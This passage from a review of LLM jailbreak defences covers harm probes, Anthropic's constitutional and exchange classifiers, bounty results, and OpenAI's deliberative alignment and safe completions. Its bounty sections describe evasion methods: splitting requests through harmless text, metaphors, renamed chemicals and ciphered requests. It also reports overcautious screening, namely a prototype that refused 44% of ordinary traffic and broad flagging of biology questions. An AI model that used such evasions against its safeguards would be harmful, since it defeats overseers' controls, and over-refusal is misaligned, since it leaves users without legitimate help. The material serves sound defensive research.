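For plain requests on the Qwen2.5 models, *A* is 0.054 and α is 0.412, so doubling the model's size cuts the error by about 25%. For wrapped requests, *A* is 0.172 and α is 0.207, so doubling the size cuts it by 13%. By these formulas, a model with 72 billion parameters has an error of about 0.009 on plain requests and 0.07 on wrapped ones. Harm is easier to read from larger models in both cases, but the error is about three times as large on wrapped requests as on plain ones at 1 billion parameters, and nearly eight times as large at 72 billion.

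The second law describes how fast the error approaches the floor as the number of labels *D* grows:

$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big) \, \frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The probe has covered half the distance from guessing to its floor when *D* equals *B* divided by √*N*. *B* is 112 for plain requests and 2,135 for wrapped ones. For a model with 9 billion parameters, that works out to about 37 labels and 710 labels. The measured results show a similar gap. This table gives the number of labels each Qwen2.5 model needed to bring the error down to 0.10:

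| Parameters | Plain requests | Wrapped requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 560,000 | Not reached |
| 3 billion | 1,400 | Not reached |
| 7 billion | 920 | Not reached |
| 14 billion | 460 | 96,000 |
| 32 billion | 350 | 29,000 |
| 72 billion | 120 | 20,000 |

Part of the difference comes from the encodings, which make up a fifth of the wrapped prompts. If a model can't read them, the probe does no better than chance when comparing two encoded prompts. That alone adds 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02 to the error, and comparisons between encoded and readable prompts could add more. The combined figure therefore overstates how much a readable story or persona hides.

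Still, the results suggest that a probe can learn to tell whether a wrapped request is harmful, given a large enough model and enough balanced examples. They don't show that it could do so with an unfamiliar wrapper, because the test requests are new but their wrappers come from the same 261 used in training. They also don't show whether a probe trained on plain requests would work on wrapped ones, because the probes tested on wrapped requests were trained on wrapped requests too. Bosco and Srinivasan's false alarms are a reason to doubt that it would.

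All 20 models are base models, so the signal can't be a by-product of refusal training. This fits the suggestion from Zhao and colleagues' experiments that a model's judgement of harm comes largely from pretraining. But a base model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so the probe's accuracy doesn't measure how often a model would refuse. Wu and Wei also tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5, where the error was lower at every size, but they used true and false statements, not harmful requests.

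## What deployed systems screen for

Anthropic has built a probe of this kind into the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe reads the model's activations as the model writes, and a larger classifier checks the exchanges that look suspicious. OpenAI's best-documented methods instead train the model itself, first to reason about a written policy and later to write safer answers.

The companies' reports show how defences perform on real traffic and against paid attackers, which small experiments can't. But developers usually test a whole system at once, so it is harder to tell which part produced the results.

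### From a written list to training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's classifiers. One screens the prompt and another screens the answer. Both learn from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, it lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining school chemistry as harmless.

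Anthropic turns the list into training data in several steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests for each category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, alone or combined, change the form of these texts but keep their meaning.
4. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
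5. Ordinary harmless conversations go into the mix to reduce false alarms.

The wrappers are meant to vary the form without changing the label. The data for the version that outside attackers tested included transformed examples of both harmful and harmless text, so a wrapper alone should be a poor guide to the label, as in WildJailbreak. Using more kinds of transformation generally made the classifiers more robust, and leaving out the harmless half of the list made them less robust.

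In one deliberate exception, the prompt classifier also learns to block attempts to agree on a code with the model or to make its answer unreadable without the prompt. The wrapper itself is the target here because the other classifier receives only the answer and could not decode it.

Sharma and colleagues turned to classifiers partly because fine-tuning the model on successful attacks had not generalized reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. When a new danger appears, a developer can also add a category to the list and generate new data without retraining the main model.

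The answer classifier has to work while the model is still writing. After each token *t*, it estimates the probability *p*ₜ that the complete answer will be harmful. Its loss is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y, p_t)$$

where *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. The first term keeps the classifier good at predicting ordinary text, which steadies the training. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, this came too late in 117 cases, where the visible part already contained harmful information.

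### Paid attackers and unfamiliar wrappers

Anthropic mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that each get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps, so an attack that works on only one question is less useful to them.

The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about weapons. About 183 people actively took part, submitting 113 reports over more than 3,000 estimated hours. None of the reported jailbreaks got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy.

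The best attacks mostly reworded the questions to look innocuous or drew out very long answers that happened to score points with the automatic grader. None of the successful attacks used the well-known universal wrappers that leave the request openly harmful. This matches the results for R2D2, which stopped most templates but few rewrites. However, attackers who know how a grader works will also choose attacks that suit it.

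Sharma and colleagues then made a comparison that is rare for deployed systems. They took a random tenth of the attackers' prompts and added one defence at a time:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Ordinary safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training looks almost useless in this comparison, but people had written these prompts to get past a model that already had safety training. They had also often changed the question so much that even a model without safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. The comparison has no row for the answer classifier alone, so it doesn't show whether screening only the answers would have worked nearly as well as screening both prompts and answers.

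A second version used smaller classifiers and a list that covered only chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the classifiers' training, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The 95% figure may be slightly high, because Sharma and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds to maximize detection on their own set of jailbreaks.

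The answer classifier did better on the unfamiliar wrappers than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues point out that it never receives the prompt, and an unfamiliar wrapper may still produce a familiar kind of answer. They also suspect that the unfamiliar wrappers made the model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious. The first explanation is close to Zhang and colleagues' argument for suppressing harmful answers in training.

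### Why the answer needs its prompt

Further testing revealed a weakness in screening prompts and answers separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through a long harmless text. Others got the model to answer in metaphors or replace chemical names with innocent ones, which can make an answer look harmless to anyone who hasn't read the prompt.

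These disguises also made the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. An attacker would have received worse help, but the gap between the two scores suggests that people could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the prompt and can use each to interpret the other. So a defence that targets the harmful answer still needs the request, at least when the request defines what the words in the answer mean.

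Cunningham and colleagues counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The cost column compares the computing power each system uses with what the separate classifiers use.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
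|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Attackers found about half as many vulnerabilities per query in the exchange classifier as in the separate classifiers, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a 13 and 2 split, or one more favorable to the exchange classifier, would still happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed for the later tests.

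The time attackers needed points the same way. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions at half detail, after 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours, so this comparison also rests on a single case.

No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence, but expert attackers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The low count in the table therefore shows only how the system held up against Anthropic's recruits under Anthropic's terms. An estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the version with the probe produced no universal jailbreak, which is encouraging, but other experts with better tools might still find one.

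### Suspicion as a reason to look again

Most traffic is harmless, so running a large classifier on everything wastes money. The third system in the table first runs a classifier about a third the size of the main one. It flags roughly 10% of exchanges, and only those reach the larger classifier. A false alarm at this stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so developers can set a low threshold and catch nearly all known attacks.

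The newest system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which needs very little extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier takes 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer raises a difficulty. A harmful exchange often opens with harmless words, but the label covers the whole exchange, so ordinary training would penalize the probe for correctly rating the opening as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens, call the result *z*ₜ, and give each position in the text a weight of

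$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k/\tau}}$$

where τ is 1 in their experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a harmless opening scores −3 and the dangerous instructions later score 3. The instructions then have about 400 times the weight of the opening, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless at almost no cost. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange also gets a large weight, which pushes the probe to avoid it.

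The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

On stored jailbreaks, combining a probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone or combining two classifiers. The probe's ranking of attacks was less similar to the classifier's than the two classifiers' rankings were to each other, so the probe and the classifier probably make different mistakes. The probe may therefore catch an attack whose wording gets past the classifier. On its own, though, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

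The same arrangement could include a detector for wrappers. Meta publishes one tool, Prompt Guard, that screens for the form of a jailbreak and another, Llama Guard, that screens for harmful content. Prompt Guard is part of Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall system (2025).

How a developer combines two such detectors affects both how many harmless prompts are blocked and how many attacks get through. Suppose the wrapper detector flags 5% of harmless prompts and the content detector flags 0.5%. If either one can block a prompt, at least 5% of harmless prompts are blocked, including many from novelists. If the content detector checks only the prompts that the wrapper detector flags, and a prompt is blocked only when both flag it, at most 0.5% of harmless prompts are blocked, but a harmful prompt gets through whenever either detector misses it. If each detector catches 90% of attacks and their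 misses are independent, blocking on either flag would stop 99% of attacks, while requiring both would stop 81%.

Cunningham and colleagues say that Anthropic's first stage targets jailbreak attempts, though it isn't a pure wrapper detector because it learns from labels about harmful content. They contrast it with OpenAI's two-stage system, which starts with a fast topic classifier. That classifier only has to recognize that a question is about biology, not decide whether it is innocent, and a slower classifier can then examine the details.

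### What a refusal rate of 0.05% leaves out

Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the newest system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect users. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new design accounts for little of the drop. The newest system also refused slightly more than the exchange classifier, which refused 0.038%.

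An average refusal rate over all traffic can hide a much higher rate for some users. If 1% of conversations concerned biology or chemistry and every refusal fell among them, an overall rate of 0.05% would be 5% for those conversations, though some of the refusals would be correct. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

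Real traffic also contains few wrappers, and neither paper reports a separate refusal rate for harmless requests inside them.

The trade-off is easier to see in newer Claude models. Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms, Fable for general use and Mythos for a restricted group of users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. They differ in their screening. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help or harm. When Anthropic launched version 5 in June 2026, it expected Fable to be about as well aligned as Mythos because the two shared the same underlying model.

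Screening starts with the subject of the request. According to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5's classifiers flag requests related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, or distillation (training one model on another's answers). A flagged request isn't necessarily refused. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions sent users to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead.

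A biology student then gets a weaker answer rather than none, so false alarms do less harm and broad screening is easier to justify. Refusal rates alone would also no longer measure the full harm to honest users. Anthropic kept the division for version 5.2 in November 2026. Fable had strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organizations in those fields could apply for access to Mythos.

### Reasoning from a written policy

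OpenAI also starts from written rules, but it teaches them to the model that answers the user. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method, which OpenAI used for o1 and its other reasoning models. These models write out a chain of thought before they reply. The method gives the model the rule, whereas ordinary refusal training leaves the model to infer it from many labelled examples.

Training begins with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has no safety training. OpenAI adds the relevant part of its policy to each safety-related prompt and has the model reason about it and answer. A grader with access to the policy filters the results. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so the model has to learn the policy and how to apply it. The same grader then supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning.

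In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for help avoiding the police in a simple letter cipher and adds instructions meant to make the model comply. In its chain of thought, the model decodes the request, notes that the user is trying to trick it, and compares the request with the policy. It then refuses. The harmful content would have been reason enough to refuse, and the disguise counts as further evidence. Explicit reasoning may help with encodings in particular, because the model can turn the request into plain English before applying the rule it knows, though one chosen example doesn't show how often that works.

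In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted StrongREJECT jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also refused fewer harmless XSTest questions. OpenAI's announcement reports strong generalization to safety situations unlike those in training, but gives no figures. The comparison with other models can't isolate the effect of the policy training, since o1 also reasons at length and the other models were trained differently. Cao and colleagues' imitation of the method is better evidence that it can work on a small open model.

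In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Mowshowitz argued that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were essentially designed against models that don't reason this way, so people could still develop attacks aimed at the chain of thought. He also thought a model could catch most jailbreaks by considering whether the prompt looked like one, but guessed that o1 works out what the user is really asking and checks that against the policy. The two strategies would get similar scores on StrongREJECT and XSTest, since neither benchmark includes benign requests wrapped in a jailbreak.

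OpenAI's public rules have since moved towards broader principles. The October 2026 Model Spec keeps firm boundaries and includes minimizing harm among its values, but drops much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI reasoned that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter. A model taught why a phishing email is harmful might handle an unfamiliar wrapper better than one taught only a rule, though that remains to be tested.

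### Safer answers to ambiguous requests

Safe completions, the method OpenAI adopted for GPT-5, still have the model reason about policy but change the test it applies. Yuan and colleagues explain that, for illicit behaviour, the model now judges whether its answer would make wrongdoing materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking instructions for wrongdoing. For example, it may describe common car-theft methods in general terms but may not give a thief detailed guidance. During fine-tuning, it learns to choose between a full answer, a restricted answer and a refusal that suggests alternatives.

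OpenAI's o3 fully answered a pyrotechnics question worded as an engineering exercise. Given the same question, GPT-5 withheld the specifications, pointed to professional standards and offered a circuit model without numbers. The wording no longer decided the outcome, because the danger lay in the figures the answer would contain.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In the better controlled of their two comparisons, they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Among the malicious prompts, it did slightly worse on requests about illicit behaviour.

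On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model's safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness, on a four-point scale, than those of the model trained to refuse. A bare refusal gets the lowest score on that scale, and safety information or useful alternatives earn a higher one, so much of the gain probably came from better refusals. Human reviewers, who didn't have OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's answer more helpful in 30%.

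The method also made failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders judged 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. An attack success rate that counts every unsafe answer equally would not show this improvement. GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than safety training, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the method. The controlled pair showed a similar shift towards milder failures on the general prompts.

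These results support judging the answer when a request has both good and bad uses. They are less informative about jailbreaks, because Yuan and colleagues grouped the prompts by apparent intent, not by whether they contained a wrapper. Their attackers were also ordinary users rather than people paid to keep trying, so the figures can't be compared with those from Anthropic's bounty programme.
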